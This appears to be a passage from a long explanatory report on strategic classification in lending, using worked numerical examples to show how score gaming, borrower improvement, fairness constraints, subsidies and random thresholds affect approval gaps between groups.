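The same idea can partly offset a difference in gaming costs. In the earlier example, two equally qualified groups, A and B, have reaches of 0.20 and 0.10. Suppose 20 per cent of A and 60 per cent of B live in lower-income areas, where the lender posts a cutoff of 0.60 instead of 0.70.

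| | Shared threshold of 0.70 | Neighbourhood thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, A / B | 100% / 80% | 100% / 92% |
| False positive rate, A / B | 0% / 0% | 4% / 0% |
| Total error | 5% | 3% |

The remaining errors hurt members of B who live in better-off areas and benefit members of A who live in poorer ones. If gaming costs depend more on income than on group, neighbourhood thresholds would work better than this, because people in poorer areas could raise their scores only a little by gaming, whichever group they belonged to. However, applicants might start to game their addresses.

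In the United States, such thresholds could also break the rule on proxies if the lender chose them to favour a racial group. A lender that chose them to help poorer borrowers, or because they predicted repayment better, would have a stronger defence.

### How a fairness adjustment can backfire

Estornell and colleagues consider a lender that knows applicants' groups when it develops its rule but not when it applies the rule. An ordinary lender chooses the most accurate threshold. A fairness-minded one chooses the threshold that maximises

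(1 − α) × accuracy − α × gap,

where the gap is the difference between the groups' approval rates, true positive rates or false positive rates, and α is the weight that the lender gives to fairness. Both lenders are naive.

For example, suppose that group A's scores run evenly from 0 to 1, while B's are concentrated at the bottom, so that the share scoring at least t is 1 − t in A and (1 − t)² in B. The groups are the same size, and the probability of repayment equals the ungamed score. At an effective threshold e, the gap in approval rates is

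(1 − e) − (1 − e)² = e(1 − e).

The gap is zero when the lender approves everyone or no one, and it peaks at 25 percentage points when e is 0.50.

If a default costs 1.5 times what a repaid loan earns, a profit-maximising lender posts a threshold of 0.60, where the gap is 24 points. A fairness-minded lender that wants a gap of at most 21 points could post either 0.30 or 0.70. It chooses 0.70 because that sacrifices about a twelfth as much profit as 0.30 would. If everyone can raise their score by 0.20 through gaming, the fairness-minded lender's effective threshold falls to 0.50, where the gap peaks at 25 points. The profit-maximising lender's effective threshold falls past that peak to 0.40, where the gap is still 24 points.

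The general proof needs the gap to have a single peak and everyone to have the same reach.

1. Gaming lowers both lenders' effective thresholds by the same amount.
2. Before gaming, the fairness-minded lender has the smaller gap. If it also has the higher threshold, that threshold must be above the peak, because below the peak a higher threshold means a wider gap.
3. At some reach, the fairness-minded lender's effective threshold is exactly at the peak. The ordinary lender's is then below the peak, so its gap is smaller.
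4. With a longer reach, both effective thresholds are below the peak. The fairness-minded lender's is still the higher of the two, so its gap is still wider, until the reach is so long that both lenders approve everyone.
5. If the fairness-minded lender instead has the lower threshold, that threshold must be below the peak, and gaming narrows its gap. The ordinary lender's gap either widens as its threshold falls towards the peak or, once past the peak, remains wider because its threshold is higher. No reach reverses the order.

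A reversal is therefore possible if and only if the fairness-minded lender is stricter. The proof doesn't depend on why the ordinary lender chose its threshold, so it applies whether that lender maximises profit or accuracy.

### Which metrics make the lender stricter?

The gap in approval rates between the groups is largest when the threshold is at the score that is equally common in both groups, relative to their size. The gap in true positive rates peaks where this holds among qualified members only, and the gap in false positive rates peaks where it holds among unqualified members only. A small fairness adjustment moves the threshold away from the peak of the gap being reduced, so the lender becomes stricter if its ordinary threshold is above the peak and more lenient if it is below.

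Estornell and colleagues locate these last two peaks by assuming that people with the same score are equally likely to be qualified in both groups. If A also has the larger qualified share, the peak for false positive rates always comes at the lowest score, followed by the peak for approval rates and then the one for true positive rates. In the example, they are at about 0.33, 0.50 and 0.67. The ordinary threshold of 0.60 is above the first two but below the third, so a lender that wants more equal true positive rates lowers its threshold. If it aims for a gap of 25 points, it posts a threshold of 0.50.

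The table gives the gaps in percentage points, with the ordinary lender first and the fairness-minded lender second.

| Reach, same for everyone | Approval rates (0.60 / 0.70) | True positive rates (0.60 / 0.50) | False positive rates (0.60 / 0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 / 21.0 | 28.8 / 25.0 | 9.6 / 6.3 |
| 0.10 | 25.0 / 24.0 | 25.0 / 19.2 | 12.5 / 9.6 |
| 0.20 | 24.0 / 25.0 | 19.2 / 12.6 | 14.4 / 12.5 |
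| 0.30 | 21.0 / 24.0 | 12.6 / 6.4 | 14.7 / 14.4 |
| 0.40 | 16.0 / 21.0 | 6.4 / 1.8 | 12.8 / 14.7 |

The approval gap reverses once the reach exceeds 0.15, and the gap in false positive rates reverses once the reach exceeds about 0.32. The lender that pursues equal opportunity avoids both reversals because it narrowed the gap by approving more people.

Equal opportunity does not always provide this protection. If a default cost about 4.6 times what a repaid loan earns, as Hardt, Price and Srebro's cutoff implies, the ordinary threshold would be 0.82, above all three peaks. A small adjustment for any of the metrics would make the lender stricter. Lenders with expensive defaults are therefore more exposed to reversals.

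The paper assumes that the most accurate threshold is where an applicant's chance of being qualified equals the average for all applicants. That threshold maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, but accuracy is highest where the chance is 50 per cent. The two thresholds coincide only if half of all applicants are qualified. The difference affects where to look for a reversal, but not the proof above.

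The assumption that equal scores mean equal repayment also conflicts with the delinquency rates that Bakker and colleagues found among Black and White Americans with a score of 650. The gaps could still have a single peak in American credit data, but someone would have to check.

### Why the stricter rule can also be more accurate

A lender that raises its threshold for fairness loses some accuracy if nobody games, but it also approves fewer unqualified people who game their scores. In the example, the most profitable effective threshold is 0.60. With a reach of 0.20, the ordinary lender posts 0.60 but has an effective threshold of 0.40, and it loses the profit from about 52 repaid loans per 1,000 applicants. The lender that posts 0.70 for parity has an effective threshold of 0.50 and loses the profit from only about 12. It does better only because its parity adjustment happened to move its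 threshold toward 0.80, which a lender anticipating gaming would have posted.

Estornell and colleagues prove that, when scores perfectly separate qualified from unqualified people, a stricter threshold can be at least as accurate as the ordinary one once people game the score. It is enough that the share of applicants who can game their way past the ordinary threshold, plus the share who can game their way past the stricter one, is at least the share who start between the two.

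A smaller gap in approval rates also doesn't always mean that a lender is doing better. With a reach of 0.40, the ordinary lender in the example approves 80 per cent of A and 64 per cent of B, while the fairness-minded one approves 70 and 49 per cent. The ordinary lender has the smaller gap because it lends more freely, including to people with only a 20 per cent chance of repaying. Members of B therefore get more loans from it, including more that they can't repay.

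### What happened in the experiments?

Estornell and colleagues used three datasets common in fairness research. They predicted whether defendants would reoffend, whether law students would pass the bar exam, and whether communities had high crime. They divided each dataset into two groups by race.

They first tested four features from each dataset, one at a time, and found the most accurate threshold and the fairness-minded one for each. In their plots for the law-school and reoffending data, the fairness-minded threshold was higher for every feature except a count of juvenile offences, for which the gap was negligible at any threshold. Errors and gaps also had roughly the single-valley and single-peak shapes that the theorem needs. The other combinations of dataset and metric looked similar. These tests establish that the conditions for a reversal are common in such data, and the theorem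 implies that some range of reaches would produce one.

The researchers then trained models on all the ordered features together. They compared three ordinary methods (logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks) with two methods that add a fairness constraint. An algorithm searched for the best way for each person to game each model within a given budget. As the budget grew, the gaps under both kinds of model tended to rise and then fall, as they do with a single threshold. In some cases, mainly in the law-school and crime data, the ordinary model had the smaller gap over a range of budgets.

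The theory is weaker when the model uses several features. If a fairness-constrained model approves only some of the people the ordinary model approves, some pattern of gaming costs will produce a reversal, but that pattern may not be realistic. For linear models, a more plausible kind of cost, which depends only on how far a person's features move, is enough to produce a reversal.

The gaming in all these experiments is simulated. People can't easily alter the number of past offences on their record, and a community can't game its crime statistics the way an applicant games a credit score. The results are better evidence of how fairness constraints change decision rules than of how often gaming would undo the constraints' effects in lending.

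### What a difference in gaming costs adds

The reversal can occur even when gaming costs are equal, because it comes from differences in the groups' scores. When costs differ and A has the longer reach, the approval gap after gaming is the gap that would exist if everyone had B's reach, plus the share of A whose original scores fall between the two groups' effective thresholds. If B has the longer reach, that share is subtracted instead.

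In the example, the gaps in approval rates, in percentage points, are as follows.

| Reach, A / B | Ordinary lender, 0.60 | Fairness-minded lender, 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 / 0.10 | 25 | 24 |
| 0.20 / 0.10 | 35 | 34 |
| 0.20 / 0.20 | 24 | 25 |
| 0.10 / 0.20 | 14 | 15 |

A difference of 0.10 in reach changes the gap by 10 points, while the choice between the two thresholds changes it by 1. The difference in reach has the same effect on both lenders' gaps because A's scores are evenly spread. If A's scores were instead concentrated at the top, so that a share 1 − t² scored at least t, A's advantage in reach would add 9 points to the ordinary lender's gap and 11 to the fairness-minded lender's. The extra 2 points would cancel the 2-point improvement that the fairness-minded lender would otherwise achieve.

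The rule that only a stricter lender's adjustment backfires can also fail when the groups face different gaming costs. Suppose that, with the original scores, the lender again lowers its threshold from 0.60 to 0.50 to make true positive rates more equal. This time gaming costs B less, so B's reach is 0.30 and A's is 0.10. At 0.60, the lender would approve 75.0 per cent of A's qualified members and 78.4 per cent of B's. At 0.50, it approves 84.0 and 89.6 per cent. The gap in B's favour widens from 3.4 to 5.6 points, although qualified members of both groups are more likely to get a loan.

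### Can the lender avoid a reversal by anticipating gaming?

One response is for the lender to measure the gap as it will be after people game their scores. This is simple if everyone has the same known reach. With a reach of 0.20, the ordinary lender posts a threshold of 0.80 and the fairness-minded lender posts 0.90, which restores the effective thresholds of 0.60 and 0.70 and the gaps of 24 and 21 points. More generally, a lender that minimises errors subject to a limit on the gap after gaming will stay within that limit if some threshold can meet it and the lender predicts people's responses correctly.

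The adjustment can fail if the lenders underestimate the reach. Suppose both lenders believe the reach is 0.10 when it is really 0.30. They post thresholds of 0.70 and 0.80, but their effective thresholds are 0.40 and 0.50, so the order of the gaps reverses again. In this example, the reversal happens if the lenders underestimate the reach by more than 0.15. Overestimating it doesn't cause a reversal, but it makes both lenders refuse more people who would have repaid.

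Anticipating gaming also doesn't let a lender achieve with one threshold what it could achieve with two. If the reach is 0.20 in A and 0.10 in B, every posted threshold from 0.20 to 1 leaves an approval gap of at least 19 points. A smaller gap would require a threshold under 0.20, which would approve all of A and more than 81 per cent of B. The lender may predict the gap exactly and still have no acceptable way to close it.

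*Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) builds fairness into training while accounting for how people respond, but it measures fairness by the highest error rate in any group rather than the gap between groups. A lender using this standard gains nothing by making more mistakes about the better-off group to match the other. This avoids one cause of the reversal, but it doesn't guarantee equal approval rates or equal true positive rates. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, the lender that anticipated gaming came close to equal opportunity, but it could set a separate threshold for each racial group, so its success is weak evidence of what a shared threshold can achieve.

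## What changes when borrowers can improve their ability to repay?

So far, we have assumed that raising a score does not make a borrower more likely to repay. But borrowers can also raise their scores by clearing debts or finding steadier work, which does make them more likely to repay. When this kind of improvement is possible, a threshold affects both which applicants the lender approves and how many become qualified. A fairness constraint can raise or lower the number who become qualified.

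### Gaming, improving or doing nothing

In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, applicants can game, improve or do nothing. Gaming costs C_M and improvement costs C_I, and each raises the score by a random amount. Improvement costs more but tends to raise the score further. It also makes an unqualified person qualified for certain, even if the new score still falls short. An applicant who starts a distance d below the threshold compares three payoffs:

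- gaming: Pr(gaming adds at least d) − C_M
- improving: Pr(improvement adds at least d) − C_I
- doing nothing: 0

Suppose gaming costs 0.2 and adds between 0 and 0.4 to a borrower's score, with every amount equally likely, while improvement adds between 0.2 and 0.5. The borrower's choice then depends on the cost of improving and the distance to the threshold.

| Cost of improving | People game if they are short by | People improve if they are short by |
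|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | less than 0.12 | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| 0.65 | less than 0.18, or 0.26 to 0.32 | 0.18 to 0.26 |
| 0.80 | less than 0.32 | never |

In the first row, someone 0.10 short has a 75 per cent chance of succeeding by gaming, which is worth 0.55 after the cost. Improving is certain to succeed but is worth only 0.50, so the person games. At 0.15 short, gaming is worth 0.425, so the person improves. In the second row, people far from the threshold game because it costs little and might succeed. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, only these three patterns are possible. The lender's threshold moves the bands up or down the scale, but the costs and the likely gains determine which pattern a group follows.

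### How equal approval rates can weaken the incentive to invest

Economists had already studied a version of this problem in hiring. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, considered employers who see a worker's group and an imperfect test result, but not whether the worker is qualified. Workers decide beforehand whether to pay to become qualified. A worker does so if

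cost < value of the better job × (true positive rate − false positive rate).

In Zhang and colleagues' imitation model, the difference between the two rates is also the benefit of gaming. The benefit is therefore small when the standard is very low or very high, and the same standard would maximize the rewards for both investment and imitation.

Employers' beliefs can be self-fulfilling in this model. If they expect few members of a group to be qualified, they may set a standard that discourages investment, and few members then become qualified. This can happen even if the groups start out identical.

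Requiring employers to give both groups the better job at the same rate can make matters worse. In one of Coate and Loury's examples, workers pass the test, fail it or get an unclear result. Suppose 70 per cent of qualified workers pass, 80 per cent of unqualified workers fail, and the rest get an unclear result. The better job is worth 0.7 to a worker, and the costs of becoming qualified are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An employer gains two-thirds as much from a qualified worker in that job as it loses from an unqualified one, and the minority makes up 5 per cent of workers. Their formulas then give the following results.

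| | Majority | Minority, no constraint | Minority, equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the better job if qualified | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Chance of the better job if unqualified | 20% | 0% | 37% |
| Share who become qualified | 56% | 49% | 44% |
| Share who get the better job | 65% | 34% | 65% |

Without the constraint, employers promote majority workers whose results are unclear but not minority workers with the same results. To equalise promotion rates, they start promoting minority workers with unclear results, along with about a fifth of those who fail. Many more minority workers get the better job, but fewer become qualified, because being qualified now raises their chance of promotion by 63 percentage points instead of 70. Coate and Loury call this outcome patronising, and in this example it is the only stable one under the constraint.

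Equal rates can instead eliminate the stereotype. This happens if a stricter standard always reduces the share of workers who get the better job, even after they adjust their investment, because equal rates then require equal standards. In laboratory experiments, Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) easily reproduced most features of this benign outcome, but their results differed from the patronising one. The patronising outcome is therefore better established as a theoretical possibility than as a prediction of behaviour.

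Coate and Loury also considered groups with different investment costs. If both groups face standards below the one that best rewards investment, even a modest preference for the high-cost group widens the gap in qualifications. If both standards are above that level, the same preference narrows the gap.

### How groups settle at unequal qualification levels

*The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) extended this model to groups whose records look different even when their members are equally qualified. In each round, people decide whether to invest, with no option of gaming the rule, and the institution then updates its rule.

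Suppose two groups are the same size and each has a rule that classifies its members perfectly. When applied to the other group, either rule misjudges a tenth of the qualified members and a tenth of the unqualified ones. Approval is worth 0.8 to a borrower, and the cost of investing in the ability to repay is spread uniformly from 0 to 1 within each group. If the lender applies group 1's rule to everyone, 80 per cent of group 1 invest. In group 2, investing raises the chance of approval by only 80 percentage points (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate), so 64 per cent invest. A lender that gains more from a right approval than it loses from a wrong one prefers the rule that fits the more qualified group, so the gap persists. If group 2 had started ahead, it would have kept the advantage.

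If group 2's investment costs instead run from 0 to 2, it can't get ahead of group 1. Even under the rule that suits group 2, only 40 per cent of its members would invest, compared with 64 per cent of group 1. The institution therefore settles on group 1's rule, and group 2's qualified share falls to 32 per cent. Separate rules would raise that share to 40 per cent and leave group 1 at 80, removing the part of the gap caused by misjudgement but not the part caused by group 2's higher costs.

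A lender usually loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan, which changes the result. Liu and colleagues prove that, with equal investment costs, such a lender never settles on a single rule. It adopts the rule that fits the less qualified group, whose members then invest more, and switches to the other group's rule in the next round. With the unequal costs above, the same formulas imply that the lender would settle on the rule that suits group 2, the high-cost group.

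Separate rules can also do harm when no rule classifies a group perfectly. Liu and colleagues simulated investment using the 2003 credit scores, with costs spread evenly from 0 to 1 in every group. Separate rules raised the qualified shares of white and Asian borrowers and lowered those of Black and Hispanic borrowers, in each case by less than 3 percentage points. They also simulated other cost distributions, chosen so that a group could settle at either a high or a low qualified share under its own rule. If the starting share was too low or too high, one group ended up with a far smaller qualified share than it would have under a shared rule.

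### When anticipating gaming leads to more improvement

An anticipating lender in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* takes both gaming and improvement into account. For a group with a qualified share q before anyone responds, its expected profit per applicant is

gain × [q × Q + (1 − q) × I] − loss × (1 − q) × U.

Here Q is the share of initially qualified people who get approved by any route, I is the share of initially unqualified people who improve and get approved, and U is the share of initially unqualified people who get approved without improving. A naive lender ignores I and the effects of gaming on Q and U.

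In the first pattern, where people near the threshold game and those further away improve, a slightly higher threshold changes I in three ways:

1. Applicants at the score r, where people switch from improving to gaming, now improve. This adds f₀(r), where f₀ is the density of unqualified people's scores.
2. Applicants at o, the lowest score from which improving is worthwhile, now do nothing. They were indifferent, so their chance of success was exactly C_I, and the lender loses C_I × f₀(o).
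3. Some improvers who would have just reached the old threshold miss the new one. Call their density m.

The net change per unit rise in the threshold is f₀(r) − C_I × f₀(o) − m. The lender's best threshold is where this change and the changes in gaming and honest approvals cancel out.

The paper proves that the anticipating lender's higher threshold leads to more improvement among both qualified and unqualified people. Unqualified people who were close enough to the threshold to game their scores are now far enough away that improving is the better choice. The proof requires symmetric score distributions with limited overlap between qualified and unqualified people, and several restrictions on the costs and gains.

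The result can reverse if those restrictions don't hold. When most of a group is unqualified, the lender may try to stop gaming by raising the threshold so high that people can't reach it by improving either. Anticipation then leads to less improvement by unqualified people. When the score distributions overlap more, anticipation can also lead to more gaming by unqualified members of a majority-qualified group.

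### How fairness constraints affect improvement

Unqualified people rarely improve when the threshold is very low, because they can pass without improving, or when it is very high, because improvement rarely succeeds. Improvement peaks in between, so lowering a group's threshold reduces improvement if the threshold is below the peak and can increase it if the threshold is above the peak.

The paper's theorem on fairness constraints covers thresholds below the peak and assumes that the constraint raises the advantaged group's threshold and lowers the disadvantaged group's. Under these conditions, improvement rises in the advantaged group and falls in the disadvantaged group. This holds for demographic parity and equal opportunity, with either naive or anticipating lenders. The disadvantaged group can get loans more easily but has less reason to improve. The effect depends on where the threshold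 started, as it does when borrowers can only game their scores.

### The credit-score experiments

The paper tests these results on the 2003 credit scores. Gaming costs 0.2 and improvement costs 0.3 for all groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, gaming adds between 0.07 and 0.45 to a score. Improvement adds between 0.45 and 0.85 for unqualified people and between 0.57 and 0.97 for qualified people. Each run without a fairness constraint uses 1,000 simulated applicants per group, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

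The lender that anticipated borrowers' responses set a higher threshold for every group than the naive lender did. It made more profit, and borrowers' ability to repay improved more. With all four groups in the simulation, nearly everyone became qualified, and true and false positive rates both approached 100 per cent. The high false positive rate did little harm because few unqualified people were left.

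The naive lender also led some people to improve their ability to repay, but it refused many of them because it hadn't allowed for the change. Its false positive rates were close to 100 per cent under most policies, and more unqualified people remained, so it made more bad loans. Its policy for Black borrowers under demographic parity was the exception, approving about 60 per cent of qualified people and 30 per cent of unqualified ones.

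In the comparison between white and Black borrowers, both fairness constraints reduced improvement by Black borrowers when the lender was naive. Demographic parity changed the naive lender's thresholds most. It lowered the threshold for Black borrowers until many passed without effort and others could pass by gaming. The anticipating lender satisfied either constraint with only small changes to its thresholds, and a larger share of Black borrowers ended up qualified than under the naive lender.

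The paper describes this as fairness "for free". A fairness constraint costs a lender nothing only if the lender's most profitable thresholds already satisfy it. That nearly happens here because almost everyone becomes qualified and gets approved, so approval rates and true positive rates are each almost equal across groups. With the cost of gaming at 0.1 and the cost of improvement at 0.9, nobody improved. The anticipating lender then had to move its thresholds much further to satisfy either metric, and its profit fell.

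The finding that nearly everyone improves depends on very large score gains. According to the paper's sources, improvement typically raises a score by 45 to 85 points, and gaming raises it by 7 to 45. On a scale from 300 to 850, the gain from improvement is 8 to 15 per cent of the range, but the simulation uses 45 to 85 per cent, or roughly 250 to 470 points. With gains that large, improvement is worthwhile for an unqualified person up to 0.71 below the threshold, so when the threshold is near 0.5, every unqualified person is close enough to try. With the gains reported in the sources, the limit would be about 0.13, and many unqualified people would do nothing.

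For fairness to come at little or no cost, the lender must therefore anticipate how people respond, and borrowers must be able to afford improvements that raise their scores to the threshold and actually lead to repayment. Both groups also need similar access to these improvements, and the simulations assume they have it.

### One threshold change, two responses

In the earlier example, raising a score by gaming costs 5 per unit in group A and 10 in group B. Scores in both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and people at 0.5 or above are qualified. Suppose everyone can also improve at a cost of 0.8, and that improving raises a person's score by 0.15 and makes an unqualified person qualified.

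Members of group A never improve, because raising their score by 0.15 through gaming costs only 0.75. They game if they are within 0.20 of the threshold. Members of group B game if they are within 0.08 of the threshold, where gaming costs less than 0.8, and improve if they are between 0.08 and 0.15 below it.

| | Posted threshold 0.70 | Posted threshold 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified people who game, share of A / B | 0% / 0% | 10% / 0% |
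| Unqualified people who improve, share of A / B | 0% / 0% | 0% / 5% |
| Qualified share after responses, A / B | 50% / 50% | 50% / 55% |
| Approval rate, A / B | 50% / 45% | 60% / 55% |
| True positive rate, A / B | 100% / 90% | 100% / 100% |
| False positive rate, A / B | 0% / 0% | 20% / 0% |

Groups A and B differ only in the cost of gaming. Lowering the shared threshold from 0.70 to 0.60 leads unqualified members of A to game and unqualified members of B to improve. Improvement was out of reach for B's unqualified members at 0.70.

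If the groups are the same size and a lender gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses on a default, it makes the same profit at either threshold. If defaults cost it more, it prefers 0.70, and B's members lose their chance to improve because A's members can game the score easily. A lender that could use separate thresholds would set 0.70 for A and 0.58 for B. It would make no mistakes, and 7 per cent of B would become qualified.

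### Is lowering credit utilisation gaming or improvement?

The example assumes that the lender knows which actions make people more likely to repay, but in practice this is often unclear. The earlier borrower with $3,000 of card debt could lower their utilisation from 75 to 30 per cent either by opening a new card or by paying off $1,800. A score based only on utilisation would be the same in both cases, although the new card leaves the debt at $3,000 and the repayment cuts it to $1,200.

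Researchers differ on which actions count as gaming and which as improvement. Hu and colleagues and Milli and colleagues treat opening credit lines as gaming, and *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* does the same for opening several accounts. It counts on-time repayment and credit-builder loans as improvement, although an article it cites describes the results of those loans as mixed. Milli and colleagues, however, treat paying down debt as gaming when they argue from the wage gap that groups face unequal gaming costs. Keswani and Celis argue that using spare cash to clear a debt, instead of saving it, may leave a person's ability to repay unchanged. Liu and colleagues use the term "investment" only for changes such as taking a stable job.

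Repaying debt can be considered improvement because it reduces what a borrower owes and the interest on it. But it may use up savings the borrower would need after losing a job, and the reduction in debt may last only until the loan application is over. A new card could help with repayment by providing a reserve, or hurt it by making it easier to borrow too much. The score gains that *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* cites don't settle whether either action improves the ability to repay, because they measure scores and not later repayment. A lender could learn more by helping randomly chosen borrowers lower their utilisation in each way and comparing their defaults with those of similar borrowers.

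Whether borrowers' actions improve their ability to repay affects which approvals count as mistakes. Suppose A's members reach the shared threshold of 0.60 by opening credit cards, while B's 5 per cent reach it by paying down debt. The approval rates are 60 per cent for A and 55 per cent for B, regardless of how these actions affect repayment.

| Which practice makes people qualified? | Qualified share after responses, A / B | False positive rate, A / B |
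|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% / 50% | 20% / 10% |
| Only paying down debt | 50% / 55% | 20% / 0% |
| Only opening cards | 60% / 50% | 0% / 10% |
| Both | 60% / 55% | 0% / 0% |

If neither practice helps people repay, the groups are equally qualified and A's 5-point lead in approvals consists of extra wrong approvals. If both do, the lead matches a real difference in repayment, and a lender that removed it to satisfy demographic parity would have to reject some people who would repay or approve some who wouldn't. If only paying down debt helps, B should have the higher approval rate, so even equal approval rates would wrongly favour A.

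The same distinction applies to refusals. If a borrower tries a practice and still falls short, refusing them is correct if the practice was gaming, but wrong if it made them qualified. An auditor who treated every such attempt as gaming would miss the newly qualified borrowers whom a naive lender refuses, and so would overstate the lender's true positive rate.

Many practices probably fall between gaming and real improvement. Suppose someone raises a score from 0.45 to 0.60 while their chance of repaying rises from 45 to 52 per cent. The score now overstates that chance by 8 points, yet a lender that breaks even at 50 per cent should approve the loan. If the chance had risen only to 48 per cent, the borrower would still have improved, but the lender would lose money on average by approving the loan.

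## Do subsidies, random thresholds or less disclosure reduce the disparity?

A lender that must use one rule for everyone can't set group-specific thresholds to offset a difference in gaming costs. It could instead pay part of the high-cost group's costs, decide some cases by chance, or reveal less about its rule. Each can narrow a gap between the groups, but a subsidy can leave both groups worse off, and secrecy can make them equal by leading both to waste money. Random thresholds do better in simple models, provided the lender keeps its promise to randomize.

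### How a subsidy can hurt the people who receive it

Hu and colleagues consider a lender that pays a fixed share of what members of the high-cost group, B, spend on gaming. The lender chooses this share and a common threshold to minimise its errors plus the cost of the subsidy. They prove that in some cases the lender's best choice makes some members of each group worse off and no members better off.

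The subsidy lowers the cost to B's members of raising their scores, but it also gives the lender a reason to raise the threshold. A higher threshold keeps out unqualified members of A, and with the subsidy it excludes fewer of B's qualified members than it would without one. B is worse off if the higher threshold hurts its members more than the subsidy helps them.

In the paper's main example, the two groups are the same size and scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Members of A are qualified at scores of 0.40 or above, and members of B at 0.30 or above. Raising a score from 0 to x costs 8√x + x in A and 12√x in B. Each kind of error costs the lender 1, and each unit of subsidy counts as 0.75. The thresholds below are the paper's, and the rates follow from them.

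| | No subsidy | Lender pays 44% of B's costs |
|---|---|---|
| Posted threshold | 0.398 | 0.546 |
| Effective threshold, A / B | 0.272 / 0.300 | 0.400 / 0.348 |
| Approval rate, A / B | 72.8% / 70.0% | 60.0% / 65.2% |
| True positive rate, A / B | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93.2% |
| False positive rate, A / B | 31.9% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Social burden, A / B | 0 / 0.07 | 0.12 / 0.21 |
| Total error | 6.4% | 2.4% |
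| Errors plus weighted subsidy, per applicant | 0.064 | 0.052 |

The lender now refuses qualified members of B who start between 0.300 and 0.348, all of whom got loans before. Others in B still get a loan but pay more for it. Someone who starts at 0.35 used to spend 0.47 and now spends 0.99, even after the subsidy. In A, unqualified members lose their loans, and some qualified members have to game for the first time. Only the lender gains. (Its gain depends on averaging the subsidy over all applicants, as the errors are. The paper's formula averages it over B alone, which would raise the lender's total to 0.081.)

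The subsidy eliminates the gap in false positive rates, but equal opportunity, which held before, now fails. The approval gap also grows, from 2.8 points in A's favour to 5.2 points in B's.

Whether the subsidy harms B depends on the threshold the lender would have posted without it. With no subsidy, a threshold of 0.546 would have produced a total error of 6.5 per cent, barely more than the 6.4 per cent at 0.398. A lender using the stricter threshold would have refused everyone in B below 0.430, so a subsidy would have helped many of them.

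The same is true in the earlier example, where everyone at 0.5 or above is qualified and each unit of score costs 5 in A and 10 in B. If the lender pays half of B's costs, both groups have a reach of 0.20, and the lender makes no mistakes with a threshold of 0.70. If it was already posting 0.70, the subsidy brings in the fifth of B's qualified members it used to refuse and halves B's burden from 0.40 to 0.20. If it was posting 0.60 and moves to 0.70 with the subsidy, it brings in no one new and doubles B's burden from 0.10 to 0.20.

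### Can the lender avoid the harm?

Hu and colleagues reply that a lender that wants to help can avoid these outcomes by classifying applicants in the same way as before. In their main example, classifying in the same way could mean two things.

If the lender keeps its posted threshold at 0.398 and pays the same share of B's costs, nobody loses a loan and gaming becomes cheaper for everyone in B. But unqualified members of B whose scores start as low as 0.232 can now pass. The total error rises to 9.8 per cent, and the lender's errors and subsidy together come to 0.121, nearly twice the figure with no subsidy.

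The lender could instead keep approving the same members of B by posting a threshold of 0.486. It would then approve all of B's qualified members and have a total error of 2.6 per cent. Its errors and subsidy would come to 0.053, only 0.001 more than if it chose freely. B's burden would still rise from 0.07 to 0.13, and preventing that rise would add much more to the lender's errors and subsidy.

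Hu and colleagues found that flat subsidies, which cover each person's costs up to a fixed amount, can also leave both groups worse off on average, though some individuals gain. They found similar harm with linear costs, and with a lender that weights wrong refusals twice as heavily as wrong approvals. They also proved that the lender and both groups can all prefer a world where nobody can game the score.

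These results show that harm is possible, but not how often it would occur. Subsidies would also do little to remove barriers such as a lack of information. A subsidy reserved for one racial group would probably face the same legal objection as a separate threshold.

### How a random threshold weakens the incentive to game

With a fixed threshold, the last point an applicant needs is worth the whole loan. If the chance of approval rises gradually with the score, each point is worth only a little. Let f(x) be the chance of approval at score x. Nobody games if, for every pair of scores x and y with y higher,

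f(y) − f(x) ≤ c(y) − c(x),

so that no climb improves the chance of approval by more than it costs.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, by Braverman and Garg, gives an example in which a random rule is more accurate than a fixed one. Half of all applicants have a score of 1 and are unqualified, and half have a score of 2, the maximum, and are qualified. Approval is worth 1 to an applicant, and moving from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. A fixed rule is right only half the time, because if the lender approves only people with a 2, everyone will get a 2. Suppose the lender instead approves everyone with a 2 and a random half of those with a 1. Gaming then raises the chance of approval by 0.5 and costs 0.5, so applicants gain nothing by it and don't do it, and the lender is right 75 per cent of the time.

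The gain in accuracy arises here because the scale stops at 2. If higher scores existed, a lender facing a single group could often keep out the unqualified by raising a fixed threshold, but qualified applicants would then have to spend on gaming to reach it. Braverman and Garg therefore also measure efficiency, accuracy minus what qualified people spend on gaming. For a broad class of costs, they prove that a rule under which nobody games achieves the highest possible efficiency.

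Random thresholds can also remove the incentive to game in both groups, even when their costs differ. In the earlier example, suppose the lender draws a separate threshold for each applicant, uniformly between 0.40 and 0.60, after the applicant has submitted a score. Within that range, each extra 0.01 of score adds 5 percentage points to the chance of approval. Gaming the score by 0.01 costs 0.05 in A and 0.10 in B, so nobody in either group gains by doing it.

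| | Fixed threshold of 0.65 | Random threshold, 0.40 to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, A / B | 55% / 45% | 50% / 50% |
| True positive rate, A / B | 100% / 90% | 95% / 95% |
| False positive rate, A / B | 10% / 0% | 5% / 5% |
| Average spending by qualified members, A / B | 0.11 / 0.10 | 0 / 0 |
| Total error | 5% | 5% |

The random rule satisfies all three fairness metrics with the same total error, and no applicant does worse under it on average. A member of A who starts at 0.50 would have paid 0.75 to pass the fixed threshold, for a net gain of 0.25. The random rule gives that person a 50 per cent chance of a loan at no cost, which is worth 0.50. A qualified member of B who starts at 0.54 has a 70 per cent chance of a loan, up from zero under the fixed threshold.

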